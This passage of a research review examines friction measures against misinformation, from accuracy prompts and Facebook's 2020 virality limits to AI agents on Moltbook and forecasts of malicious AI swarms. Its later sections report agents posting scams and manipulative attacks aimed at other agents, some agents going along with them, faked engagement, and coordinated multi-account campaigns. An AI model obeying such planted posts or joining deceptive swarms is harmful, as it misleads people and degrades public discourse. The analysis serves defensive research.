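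In the hour after the first reminder, people who had shared misinformation in the week before the experiment were 2.6% less likely to share any if they were sent the reminder. In absolute terms, that is at most about six fewer sharers for every 10,000 people. The number of other posts they shared did not change detectably, so the reminder affected misinformation in particular. Over the full three weeks, however, the researchers found no detectable effect.

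On Twitter, an academic team showed reminders much more often, about three a day for at least eight days. The team ran them as advertisements, using 50 different videos so that people would not learn to ignore them. Three experiments covered 75,763 active users who had recently shared links to low-quality sites, tweets about a "deep state" conspiracy, or hashtags from an anti-vaccination protest in Canada. The reminders reduced the sharing of such content by 3.7%. Only about 60% of targeted users saw any of the advertisements, and the estimated reduction among those who did was 6.3%.

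On Twitter, it is less clear that the reminders specifically reduced sharing of low-quality content. Sharing of other posts barely changed, and the difference between this effect and the effect on low-quality posts was just large enough to be statistically significant. But the proportion of users' tweets that were low-quality did not fall significantly. The measure was also rough, because it counted links to poorly rated sites in two of the experiments and protest hashtags in the third, and a protest hashtag is not necessarily a false claim.

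In a fourth experiment, with 81,290 less active users who had not recently shared links to low-quality sites, the reminders had no detectable effect. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, the overall effect was no longer significant. They concluded that reminders should go to people who are likely to share misinformation, since other users share little of it to begin with.

The change to the retweet button worked better on Democrats than on Republicans, but the Twitter team found no sign of such a gap with reminders. Some researchers who had disagreed about whether reminders work for conservatives worked together to test it. In *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, Martel, Rathje and colleagues combined 21 studies with 27,828 participants and analysed the data in 70 ways. Accuracy prompts improved people's choices about what to share in every analysis. The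 2020 Twitter button may have had a different result because it asked for a comment without mentioning accuracy, and conservatives may have been more willing to skip the comment.

*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) reports no meaningful effect from two preregistered Twitter campaigns aimed at 967,640 users. The campaigns tested a 30-second video that taught viewers to recognise emotional manipulation, rather than a prompt before resharing. A comparison group saw a video about how children learn.

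Very few of the targeted users saw either video. For privacy reasons, Twitter delivered the advertisements to only a random part of the list the researchers uploaded. Roozenbeek and colleagues estimate that about 7.5% of the people on the list could have benefited. If the video had reduced sharing of unreliable links by 6.3% among those people, the average for the whole list would have fallen by only about 0.5%. A fall that small would be very hard to detect, and the researchers attribute the result mainly to the low exposure.

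They also found that the apparent effect depended on the time window they examined. Some windows gave statistically significant results, occasionally in opposite directions, which the researchers regard as noise. The Facebook result also comes from one window, the first hour. It is more credible because Meta could see exactly when each user received a reminder, but it shows only a brief effect.

### Why the results differ

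Much of the disagreement comes from what each prompt asked people to do. Twitter's button asked for a comment, and most people who responded typed very little. The warning in the survey told people to think about false news just before they chose, with all four tweets fresh in their minds. An advertisement carries a similar message, but people scroll past it, and the next false story may not appear in their feed for hours. These differences help explain why the messages reduced false sharing by 41% in the survey but by only a few per cent on real platforms.

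In the simulation by Jahn and colleagues, prompts that only blocked reshares did not change the average quality of posts, much as Ershov and Morales found for news outlets. Quality rose only when users also learned from the prompts to choose posts for their quality instead of picking the most engaging ones.

When prompts stopped one reshare in ten and everyone learned from them, the average quality of posts rose by more than a third. Stopping more reshares brought no further gain, because it kept users who had learned to recognise good posts from sharing them.

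The learning is an assumption of the model, though, and the field experiments show little sign of it. On Facebook, the effect was undetectable over three weeks. On Twitter, the effect was no stronger at the end of the campaigns than at the beginning, though it should have grown if people were gradually learning. Both results look more like a brief shift of attention, which a platform would have to keep renewing. Guriev and colleagues point out that people may stop noticing a repeated prompt, or may form a lasting habit from it.

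The studies also differ in how much of the material was false. In the survey, half the tweets were false. In the first campaign by Roozenbeek and colleagues, only about 0.47% of users' tweets with links led to unreliable sites, even though the researchers had recruited followers of people whose tweets others had flagged as misinformation. At that rate, 47 of every 10,000 tweets with links would lead to unreliable sites. A prompt that reduced all sharing by 15% would remove about 7 of these, along with nearly 1,500 other tweets. An accuracy reminder that reduced only unreliable links by 6.3% would remove about 3 of the 47 and no other tweets.

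A prompt that reduces all sharing can therefore remove more false news than one that targets it, but it also reduces the sharing of other posts much more. Which is better depends on how much damage each false post does. Small reductions can also add up over a cascade, as in the simulations by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, but they will rarely stop a large one. If the reproduction number is 1.8, as in the big Facebook cascades, a 15% reduction brings it to 1.53 and a 6.3% reduction to 1.69.

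Platforms can avoid part of this trade-off by showing a prompt only when a post looks risky. In a randomised trial that Jahn and colleagues describe as promising, Twitter asked people to review their replies after its software had detected harmful language. *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks* (Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie et al., 2022) reports that adding visible friction to sharing in Facebook's News Feed had positive effects and made users more aware that they might be helping harmful content go viral. Services that cannot read their users' messages cannot use this approach, because they cannot identify the risky posts.

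*A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2025) proposes a prompt that would not need to identify false news. Some users would have to answer a short quiz about the platform's rules before sharing. A Norwegian public broadcaster has similarly quizzed readers on an article before letting them comment. In November, the University of Copenhagen (2025) described a field test as the next step. The researchers hoped that a large platform would take part, and planned to use a simulated one if none did.

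## What happened when Facebook limited virality?

A prompt works only if it changes what someone decides to share. Facebook can also limit a post's spread by showing it to fewer people, which works the same way whether a person or a program posted it. The company did this more heavily than usual around the 2020 US presidential election.

Large cascades of misinformation became much rarer and smaller in those months. But Facebook changed dozens of things at once, and the decline began before most of the changes, so no one can say how much any single limit contributed. In separate experiments, people who saw fewer reshares, or less content from untrustworthy sources, showed no detectable change in their opinions.

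### The emergency measures

Facebook staff had argued for limits on virality before the election. In late 2019 executive Kang-Xing Jin warned colleagues about "rampant harmful virality", according to Fox Business' *Facebook increasingly suppresses political movements it deems dangerous*. TIME reported that in April 2020 safety staff presented Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, with ideas for reducing the virality of harmful content.

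By the autumn, the company had prepared 63 emergency measures, which it called "break the glass" measures. Most are still secret. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, notes that a leaked congressional memo describes only twelve. For *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), the academic leads pieced together a timeline from that memo, press reports and a book. They asked Meta for more detail, but the company refused, saying publicity could make the measures less effective.

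One of the measures, a "virality circuit breaker", ran from 9 October to about 10 December 2020. It slowed the distribution of links to unknown websites that might contain misinformation. This is narrower than a general circuit breaker because it covered only links, and false claims can also spread in photos, videos and text. Nobody outside the company seems to know how fast a link had to spread to trigger it, or whether speed mattered.

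Other measures limited how many group invitations each user could send, demoted posts containing phrases about voter fraud, and reduced the distribution of posts reshared in long chains. Facebook lifted at least 34 of the 63 measures in December and restored several on 6 January 2021, the day a crowd stormed the US Capitol. Fortune (2021) reports that managers approved extra limits that day, including one on videos that were rapidly going viral, but only after the violence had begun.

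### A billion reshared posts

González-Bailón and colleagues, a team of academics and Meta researchers, studied about 1.02 billion posts that US adults reshared at least once between 1 July 2020 and 1 February 2021. To protect privacy, they could examine individual cascades only for posts with at least 100 reshares. These large cascades made up 1.2% of the total but drew 54.5% of the views. They classed about 114,000 of them as misinformation because Facebook's outside fact-checkers had rated the post, or one like it, false.

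Between 1 July and 1 December, the number of large cascades fell by about 30%. Large political cascades fell by about 70%, and large misinformation cascades by about 90%. The cascades that remained were also smaller. The table shows the average number of reshares in each period:

| Period | Emergency measures | Misinformation | Political posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July to 8 October 2020 | Few | 770 | 735 | 951 |
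| 9 October to 10 December 2020 | Many | 495 | 674 | 928 |
| 11 to 31 December 2020 | Fewer | 572 | 583 | 885 |
| January 2021 | Many | 534 | 645 | 798 |

When the first period of intensive measures began, the average misinformation cascade shrank by 36%, compared with 8% for political posts and 2% for all posts. Misinformation cascades grew somewhat after Facebook lifted many of the measures and shrank again in January. The number of large misinformation cascades rebounded much more, rising about tenfold by mid-December.

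The table leaves out every cascade with fewer than 100 reshares. If a limit cut a post from 150 reshares to 90, the post would disappear from the data instead of lowering the average. Some of the 90% fall may therefore come from false posts that people still shared, but fewer than 100 times. For the same reason, the averages probably understate how much a typical cascade shrank.

### What caused the decline

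Views of large misinformation cascades began to fall in July, about three months before the circuit breaker. They dropped from about 50 million a day at the start of that month to almost none just before the election on 3 November. In August, Facebook removed thousands of groups, pages and accounts linked to militias and to the QAnon conspiracy movement. By September it had stopped actively promoting some groups in people's feeds, and it made new groups wait three weeks before it would recommend them.

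González-Bailón and colleagues think tighter moderation is the simplest explanation, because both the supply of election misinformation and the demand for it should have grown as the vote approached. This is a reasonable argument that moderation as a whole had an effect. But they had no data on supply or demand, no full list of what Facebook did, and no comparison group, so they could not separate the circuit breaker's effect from that of everything else.

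The circuit breaker seems to have contributed little. Views of misinformation jumped the day after the election, when the circuit breaker had already been running for almost four weeks. Most misinformation cascades also began with posts by ordinary users, which mostly contained no links for it to slow.

The researchers relied on fact-checkers to identify misinformation, which adds to the uncertainty. They did not know why fact-checkers had examined some posts and not others, so a change in what was checked could look like a change in what people shared. The researchers also counted cascades from websites, Pages and Groups that had repeatedly spread falsehoods. By that count, the fall before the election was less dramatic, and there was no fall after 6 January, when Facebook restored several of its measures.

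### Penalties that missed most of the sharers

Facebook's standing penalties for misinformation applied mainly to Pages, which are public profiles for organisations, celebrities and media outlets, and to Groups, which users join. If fact-checkers rated two of a Page's posts false within 90 days, Facebook showed its later posts to fewer people. Groups faced the same penalty after three such posts. Users who shared misinformation from their own profiles did not face this penalty, yet they started 89% of the large misinformation cascades. González-Bailón and colleagues call this an enforcement gap.

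Focusing on Pages made some sense. The average Page had 17,956 followers, while the average user had 495 friends and could have no more than 5,000. Among large misinformation cascades, 10.6% of those that Pages started reached 100,000 views, compared with 2.7% of those that users started. But users started so many more that they still accounted for at least two-thirds of those that reached 100,000 views.

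Most of the widely seen content on Facebook went directly from a Page to its followers, but misinformation depended more on long, narrow chains of friends resharing from friends, and it spread more slowly. The researchers estimate that about 1% of users accounted for most of the resharing of misinformation.

The penalties may not have caused this pattern. People who share false stories might prefer to share them with friends. González-Bailón and colleagues think this is unlikely, because earlier studies suggest that the most active sharers want as large an audience as possible. They suggest checking whether the long chains disappeared after Facebook extended its penalties to individual users in 2021, but their own data end before then.

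From 5 November to 3 December, Facebook also demoted posts by users who had repeatedly shared misinformation in the previous 30 days. Views of misinformation fell back to very low levels in the second half of November and rose again in December, which is consistent with the measure closing the gap and its removal reopening it. This is weaker evidence, though, because Facebook was adding and lifting other measures at about the same time.

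A small minority of users also drove the growth of groups. On 15 October, Facebook limited each user to 100 group invitations, down from a limit that may have been as high as 2,250. The first "Stop the Steal" group, which promoted the false claim that fraud had decided the election, appeared on 4 November and gained more than 360,000 members before Facebook removed it the next day. 0.3% of users had brought in about 30% of its members.

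If that 0.3% is a share of the group's members, each of these inviters brought in about 100 people on average, which was also the limit on invitations. Some people ignore invitations, so the limit probably applied per day or per batch, not to a user's total, or Facebook did not fully enforce it. In the largest Stop the Steal group, 137 people had each brought in more than 500 members. Facebook's analysis found that these inviters were coordinating.

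### Removing reshares from people's feeds

All of this evidence concerns what people shared and saw. In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested whether less exposure changes what people think, in an experiment with about 23,000 consenting US Facebook users. For three months around the 2020 election, a randomly chosen group saw no reshares in their feeds. This was a large change, since reshares make up more than a quarter of feed posts, according to the paper.

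People in that group saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They also clicked and reacted less. But their feeds contained more uncivil content, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. Friends supplied a smaller share of what people saw, while Groups and Pages supplied more, according to figures in Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

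The people without reshares also knew less about the news, by 0.07 of a standard deviation (Cunningham, 2023), enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. In Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Guess explains that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so on balance reshares inform people. The loss was clear among the participants, but the researchers were less sure that it would apply to Facebook users in general. Participants were unusually heavy users, and only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation agreed to take part.

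Limiting virality did not detectably change political attitudes, including *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The estimated effect was under 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about the same size, so the experiment could have missed a smaller effect but probably not a much larger one.

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment from the same project, in which people saw about 70% less content from sources that had repeatedly posted falsehoods. The change had no measurable effect on any of the outcomes tracked, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true from false, and trust in the media.

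The cut was large in percentage terms, but according to University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), it removed only about three of the roughly 250 posts a Facebook user sees each day. The experiment also probably left most viral misinformation in place, because it focused on repeat offenders among Pages, Groups and websites. When González-Bailón and colleagues applied a similar definition, it covered only about 16,000 of their 114,000 misinformation cascades.

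Averages can also hide changes in the few people who matter most. Suppose a change in the feed made one person in a thousand one standard deviation less hostile to the other party and left everyone else unchanged. The average would move by 0.001 standard deviations, far too little for either experiment to detect. The danger from a group like Stop the Steal is that a few thousand members might act together, and surveys of average opinion measure that risk poorly.

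### One feed or the whole network

Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that the 2023 results challenged the common claim that resharing drives polarization. Platformer reported that the leaders of the academic team disagreed with Meta's account of the findings. The results are hard to interpret partly because the experiments changed a few people's feeds and left the rest of the network alone.

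The 23,000 participants made up about one in 10,000 adult US Facebook accounts. Suppose a false post has a reproduction number of 1.8, like the large cascades that Cheng and colleagues measured. Hiding reshares from all the participants would lower that number only to 1.7998, so the post would spread almost exactly as before. Hiding them from everyone would lower it to zero, and only the original poster's own audience would see the post.

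People in the experiment also talked to friends who still saw reshares, and they read posts by people whose feeds had not changed. This contact makes the two groups more alike, so the measured difference is smaller than the effect of changing everyone's feed. Iyer describes the same problem in another of the 2020 experiments, which showed some users their feeds in chronological order. Platformer adds that social networks affect how politicians campaign and how journalists write headlines, and changing a small number of users' feeds would not alter those habits.

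Cunningham tried to estimate how much the experiments understate the total effect of social media. The average survey answer came only about six weeks after the experiments began, and the experiments reduced exposure to political content by about 15%. They also took place after Facebook had already cut back partisan content for everyone. Allowing for this, Cunningham guesses that the total effect could be 10 or 20 times larger than the experiments would show. Scaling up the 0.03 limit gives 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, a large part of the 1.1 standard deviation growth in affective polarization in the United States over 40 years.

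The experiments cannot rule out the network objection, but Cunningham doubts that social media is the main cause of polarization. Polarization was growing long before these networks existed, other countries show no consistent rise, and much partisan news reaches people through television and radio. The network objection also applies to the harm from removing reshares. If reshares keep people informed, removing them for everyone could reduce knowledge more than the experiment measured, because fewer people would have news to pass on in conversation.

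### Simulated circuit breakers

A simulation can apply a limit to the whole network, but it relies on a model. Bak-Coleman and colleagues used one to test a circuit breaker on misleading claims that spread on Twitter during the same election. Once a claim had been spreading for four hours, the simulated platform cut its "virality" by 10%. Total posts about such claims fell by 45.3%.

A 10% cut has such a large effect because of how the model defines virality. It works in steps of five minutes, and in simplified form the two main equations are:

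expected posts = exp(*a* + *b* × virality)

virality = what remains from the previous step + log(followers of the latest posters)

Here *a* is the background level of discussion and *b* is how strongly virality produces new posts. Virality fades over time as people lose interest, and each new post adds to it. Virality is measured on a logarithmic scale, so cutting it by 10% removes much more than 10% of the audience.

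Suppose the latest posters have a million followers between them and nothing remains from earlier steps. Cutting the logarithm by 10% has the same effect as reducing the audience to 1,000,000^0.9, or about 251,000, a fall of 75%, and the platform repeats this cut at every step. A simulated 10% nudge, by contrast, reduced the million followers to 900,000. A real platform that showed fast-moving posts to 10% fewer people should therefore not expect a 45.3% reduction.

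Deleting everything about a claim after four hours reduced posts by 55.6%, so the circuit breaker's reduction was about four-fifths as large. Neither measure could affect posts from the first four hours, which made up nearly half the total.

With no intervention, the model reproduced the original events well, generating 10.8 million posts against 10.4 million real ones. But the researchers could not test their assumption about how Twitter users would respond to a limit. They also left out events that the model fitted badly, along with the long-running false claims about Dominion voting machines. A rumour that people keep hearing on television may be much harder to slow.

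### Coverage and speed

The 45.3% figure assumes that the platform catches every misleading claim. If it caught a random fifth of them, the reduction would be only about 9%. Catching the largest ones would help much more, since some events were thousands of times larger than others. But the platform would have to recognise them while they were still small. Speed also matters, since deletion after 30 minutes removed far more posts than deletion after four hours.

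Bak-Coleman and colleagues consider full coverage unrealistic, so they also simulated a modest package. It applied a circuit breaker to 5% of claims after two hours and deleted a fifth of those after four hours. A nudge made everyone 10% less likely to share, previously banned accounts stayed off the platform, and prominent accounts were banned if they joined in three incidents. The package reduced posts by 53.3%. A more aggressive version, with twice the coverage and half the delay, reduced them by 63.0%.

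The circuit breaker can explain little of the modest package's result, because even stopping every post about 5% of typical claims would have cut the total by only 5%. Most of the reduction must come from the nudge and the bans. The assumed nudge is stronger than accuracy reminders on real platforms, which have effects of 2% to 6%. In the simulation, a 5% nudge alone reduced posts by 15.2%, while a 10% nudge reduced them by 26.4%.

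Facebook's standing penalties relied on fact-checking, which is slow and misses many posts. The company's partners published about 300 fact-checks in the United States in January 2020, according to the University of Technology Sydney. Software matched the partners' verdicts to other posts and labelled about 180 million items that year, but only after someone had checked the first one. Misleading posts about covid-19 vaccines that nobody had flagged had an estimated 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers caught. Meta ended this kind of fact-checking in the United States in April 2025 and replaced it with notes written by users, which typically appear after a post has gone viral.

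Limits that don't depend on a post's content avoid this delay. An internal document, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a plan to test three such limits for a month in countries at risk of violence. One would slow posts moving quickly along a chain of reshares, and another would demote any post at least two reshares away from its source. The third would remove the ranking boost for posts predicted to be reshared further. Staff argued that such limits caught more of the dangerous content during crises in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia than fact-checkers or automated detection did. The document refers to "proven effects" from earlier tests but gives no figures.

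A speed limit may not suit misinformation that spreads the way it did on Facebook in 2020. Misinformation there spread more slowly than other content, so a limit based on speed alone would have slowed many popular, harmless posts first. A limit on how many reshares a post can travel from its source is better suited to misinformation's long reshare chains. It would still have affected almost every popular post to some degree, because at least 95% of the large cascades that González-Bailón and colleagues studied went two or more reshares from the source. But a Page's announcement gets most of its reshares directly from followers, so it would have lost much less of its audience than a rumour passed from friend to friend.

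## How do AI agents amplify content today?

Where researchers have measured AI agents in public, a few accounts post or comment in enormous volume, and very little of the content is passed along from one account to the next. False claims on Facebook in 2020, by contrast, depended on long chains of people resharing from one another. A rate limit would sharply reduce the agents' amplification, while a limit on how many steps an item can travel would have little effect on it.

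Agents can amplify content in four ways. They can write large numbers of original posts, relay other people's posts, fake engagement such as votes and comments so that a ranking system promotes an item, or pass claims and instructions to other agents. Researchers have observed mass posting and fake engagement on a large scale, and one unplanned episode in which agents passed information to one another. There is little evidence on relaying, and campaigns in which thousands of agents pose as independent people are still mainly a forecast.

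### A social network for agents

Most of the measurements come from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with agents posting in topic-based communities, voting on posts and replying to them. People can read the site but can take part only through an agent, usually one that runs on OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act on its owner's computer. An agent typically checks Moltbook every four hours or more and decides whether to post.

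Moltbook soon had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each (Li 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). Wiz also found that anyone could access the site's database, and the site went offline for about 44 hours from 31 January.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed the site until 6 October and found that only about 185,000 accounts had ever posted or commented. Weekly active accounts peaked at about 124,000 soon after the launch, then fell by more than 90%. By the autumn, agents were still writing roughly 10,000 posts a day, but only a few tens of new agents joined daily. Most of the detailed studies cover only the first two or three weeks, when the site was at its most chaotic.

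### How far people steered the agents

Owners write the files that set an agent's personality, interests and posting habits. They can also tell it to post something at a particular moment. Anyone with some technical skill could use a script to post through the agent's account without involving the agent.

Li tried to use timing to distinguish posts prompted by an agent's owner from scheduled ones. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while one that acts on its owner's orders should post irregularly. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to look autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. None of the site's six best-known viral themes, which included claims of consciousness and a lobster-themed religion, began with an account that clearly looked autonomous.

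These shares are rough, because a script that posts in bursts also has irregular timing. Li checked the method against the shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents back in by hand, and reports that the irregular accounts came back first. But Li also attributes a rise in regular accounts over the same few days to scheduled agents resuming before people did, which is hard to reconcile with irregular accounts coming back first.

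*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days and found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which also suggests a good deal of human involvement. Moltbook is therefore better evidence of what people do with agents and scripts than of what agents would do if left alone. A rate limit restricts an account in the same way whether or not a person is directing it.

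### Floods of posts

*When Agents Talk* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, analyzed 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days. On 31 January 2026, one account published 4,999 posts in one minute. Two accounts, probably with the same operator, published 7,179 spam posts that day, about 3% of the dataset. Some of these posts tried to trick other agents into voting for them.

In *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the share of harmful posts over the first five days peaked at 66.71% in the hour from 16:00 that afternoon. The 4,999 posts went up at 16:06, so a single script probably accounts for most of the peak. The peak is therefore weak evidence that agents in general behave worse in a crowd.

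Both teams used AI models to sort posts by type of harm, and people checked samples of the results:

| Label | First 5 days | First 17 days |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic (insults, harassment, hate) | 10.44% | 3.70% |
| Manipulative (fear appeals, false authority, demands for obedience) | 6.71% | 12.88% |
| Malicious (scams, theft of login details, abuse) | 1.43% | 1.48% |
| All harmful posts | 18.58% | 18.28%, including 0.22% without a label |

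The totals are close, though the samples overlap. The shares of toxic and manipulative posts differ widely, and 10a Labs warns that its manipulative label may be too broad. That label covers 70% of the posts the company counted as harmful, so its overall figure of nearly one post in five may be too high.

The figure for malicious posts is more reliable, because a security expert at 10a Labs checked them by hand. There were about 200 a day, including scams, attempts to steal login details and instructions to install untrustworthy software. The company counted the posts agents could encounter but did not measure how many agents obeyed them. Zhang and colleagues found that 4.9% of responses to posts containing attacks went along with them, while 7.5% warned or objected, but an agent that agrees in a comment does not necessarily act on it.

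Some of the malicious posting was as concentrated in a few accounts as the spam. Two accounts wrote the largest group, about 207 posts with fake trading signals. But about 112 posts with cryptocurrency scam links came from 112 different accounts, and no practical rate limit would stop an account that posts once.

### Fast replies, short chains

The Moltbook studies count replies instead of reshares, so they provide little evidence about relaying. A reply lengthens a discussion but, unlike a forward, does not send the post to a new audience. Long reply chains would still suggest that content moves from agent to agent, but there are very few.

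Of the 345,580 comments in Zhang and colleagues' dataset, 88.8% answered a post directly. Only 0.09% were two or more levels below that, and the maximum depth was four. Over eight months, De Marzo and colleagues found somewhat longer chains in discussions with 25 to 99 comments, typically three comments deep and rarely more than seven. Bigger discussions were wider but hardly any deeper.

Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, compared Moltbook up to July with Reddit in 2008. They found that comments on Moltbook mostly went one way, while Reddit users answered each other much more often. Only 25% of active Moltbook accounts ever commented, averaging 390 comments each, compared with 41% of Reddit users, who averaged 62.

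In the nine-day study, the median time to a first comment was 16 seconds, and 90.3% of first comments arrived within a minute. No agent has to watch the site constantly for replies to come this fast. If 10,000 agents each check in once every four hours, one arrives every 1.4 seconds on average. The people in the email campaigns described earlier took a day and a half to pass a message on. If agents ever relayed content as fast as they reply to it, a circuit breaker that waited for human review could act far too late.

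So far, fast replies have not produced long chains. An earlier analysis that Li cites found that about a third of messages duplicated viral templates. This may be a sign of relaying, but a few scripts repeating themselves would produce much the same pattern. De Marzo and colleagues warn that misinformation could persist on Moltbook indefinitely and reach everyone through a few highly connected accounts. They base this warning on theoretical results for networks of this shape, and they did not observe it happening.

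### Faked engagement

Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments on Moltbook, nearly all of them on 5 February. That was 32% of the comments Li had collected at that point, but Li's collection covers only part of the site. Agents posted about 3.86 million comments in the first fortnight, so the four accounts wrote at least 3.4% of the total.

The accounts targeted new posts with few votes, where an early comment is easy to see. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests a script posted them. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts. But Li also found that their comments varied more than those of ordinary agents, and acknowledges that there may have been several operators. After the site intervened, the four accounts' share of collected comments fell to 0.5%.

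Three of these accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in the nine-day study. Each scored above 585,000, more than 20 times the number of agents in the dataset. Registered accounts that never posted may have cast some of the votes. A more likely explanation is a voting-system flaw that another agent had described on the site.

Zhang and colleagues report that posts containing attacks scored, on average, six times as high as other posts, and they argue that the ranking system amplifies such posts. But the top four posts, all of which they class as attacks, would account for more than half of the attack posts' combined score. A few rigged scores could therefore explain much of the difference.

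Flooding continued after the first weeks. De Marzo and colleagues found that 0.8% of posts had filled up with repetitive comments or with comments from very few accounts. These posts held about half of all the comments stored by October. *MoltGraph* (2026), another analysis of the site, also describes it as "strongly shaped by a small number of high-output agents".

It is less clear whether the fakery changed what other agents read or believed. Only 0.31% of agents' votes on Moltbook were downvotes, so other agents would do little to push a rigged post back down. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found in experiments that beliefs spread further among agents in tightly knit networks than in random ones, which is typical of ideas that people adopt only after hearing them from several others. An operator with many accounts could supply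 those repeated endorsements, though the experiments did not test this on a real platform.

### Claims that pass between agents

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began leaving notes on a few small German wikis that anyone could edit. The agents had to answer a series of timed questions, and those further ahead wrote down questions and answers for others to find, though nobody had asked them to cooperate.

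De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, reconstructed what each agent could see when it decided where to write. Agents chose a page roughly in proportion to its share of the last 100 edits, so they chose a page with 20 of those edits about a fifth of the time. The number of agents that had already written on the page mattered much less. Agents also copied one another's names and wording in similar proportions.

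On these wikis, attention rose almost in proportion to posting. If a rate limit had held a page to 5 of the last 100 edits instead of 20, the page would have drawn only about 5% of the choices. De Marzo and colleagues warn that an outsider could steer such a population of agents by writing first. They infer this from how the agents copied each other and do not report a case of deliberate steering.

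Laboratory tests suggest that agents can also persuade one another in chains, but these chains break easily. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) designed ideas that encouraged agents to pass them on. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. Over ten exchanges, some ideas kept spreading but lost their original content. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

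By one estimate, an idea will tend to spread if each agent that has adopted it meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance of passing it on at each meeting. This is the same threshold as a reproduction number of one. If *p* is 10%, the threshold is ten contacts, so an idea would tend to die out under a cap of five. A reach cap could therefore work well against ideas that spread from agent to agent, unless the agents also share a page or file through which one message can reach them all.

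### The forecast of AI swarms

Days before Moltbook opened, *Science* published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), which warns of a subtler kind of campaign. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

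Schroeder and colleagues' central argument is that people often judge a claim by how many others seem to believe it. Thousands of fake users who appear independent could create a false impression of agreement in many communities at once, and real people might then spread the claim further. Older networks of automated accounts could be detected because they repeated the same text at the same time, but a swarm of AI agents could vary its wording and timing. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to test many versions of a message, harass critics and fill the web with text that later AI models will be trained on.

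The evidence supports parts of this argument. AI models have shifted firmly held beliefs in the laboratory, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people read, apparently so that programs that collect AI training data would find them. The paper does not show that any of these operations met its own definition of a swarm.

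One of its examples is the campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016. Just 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held back such human-run campaigns. That is plausible, but cheaper content does not by itself reach the other 99% of users or change their minds. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms to democracy as conditional, and say that much will depend on how platforms rank content and make money.

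Cruder attempts have already appeared on Moltbook. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or matching names, in 13.7% of agents. The largest operation they identified posted the same message about a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times under 136 names, an obvious repetition that a swarm would avoid.

Schroeder and colleagues propose several defences, which they expect to make swarms costlier to run rather than stop them. Platforms would scan constantly for accounts that act together too closely to be independent, and outsiders would audit the scans. Users could choose to have suspicious posts labelled or hidden. Stronger identity checks, which could still allow people to post anonymously, would make fake accounts more expensive. Researchers would test detection methods on simulated swarms, and an international network of observers would share evidence of real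 ones.

They also want to make manipulation less profitable by denying revenue to content that swarms spread and discounting fake engagement in rankings. Their riskiest proposal is to counter swarms with clearly labelled defensive agents. A government could use these agents to suppress dissent, so the researchers would allow them only under strict independent oversight.

These defences mostly target coordination and identity instead of volume. This makes sense because a thousand accounts that each post ten times a day produce 10,000 daily posts without any one account looking unusually busy.

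### Which caps would bind

On 5 February, Moltbook's four busiest commenters wrote at least 118,199 comments. A limit of 100 comments a day per account would have cut their total to 400. Banning replies two or more levels down would have removed only about 300 of the 345,580 comments in the nine-day study.

The same rate limit would not have stopped the cryptocurrency campaign, because each name posted its message only about 18 times. A cap on the operator's total posts would have stopped it if the site could tell that the accounts belonged to the same operator. Under a limit of 100 comments per account, an owner with the average 88 agents could still post 8,800 comments a day. The limit's effect would therefore depend on how easily operators could get more accounts.

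To counter faked engagement, a site can also count only the first few votes and comments from each operator towards a post's ranking, so the rest bring no extra visibility. This too requires the site to identify which accounts share an operator.

Limits on forwarding become more useful when people spread what agents have started. If an agent posts a false claim in a thousand human chat groups, a rate limit can restrict that initial broadcast. People may then pass the claim through long chains of friends, as they did with misinformation on Facebook, and caps on fan-out or depth would have more forwarding to limit.

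## Do AI agents respond to friction as people do?

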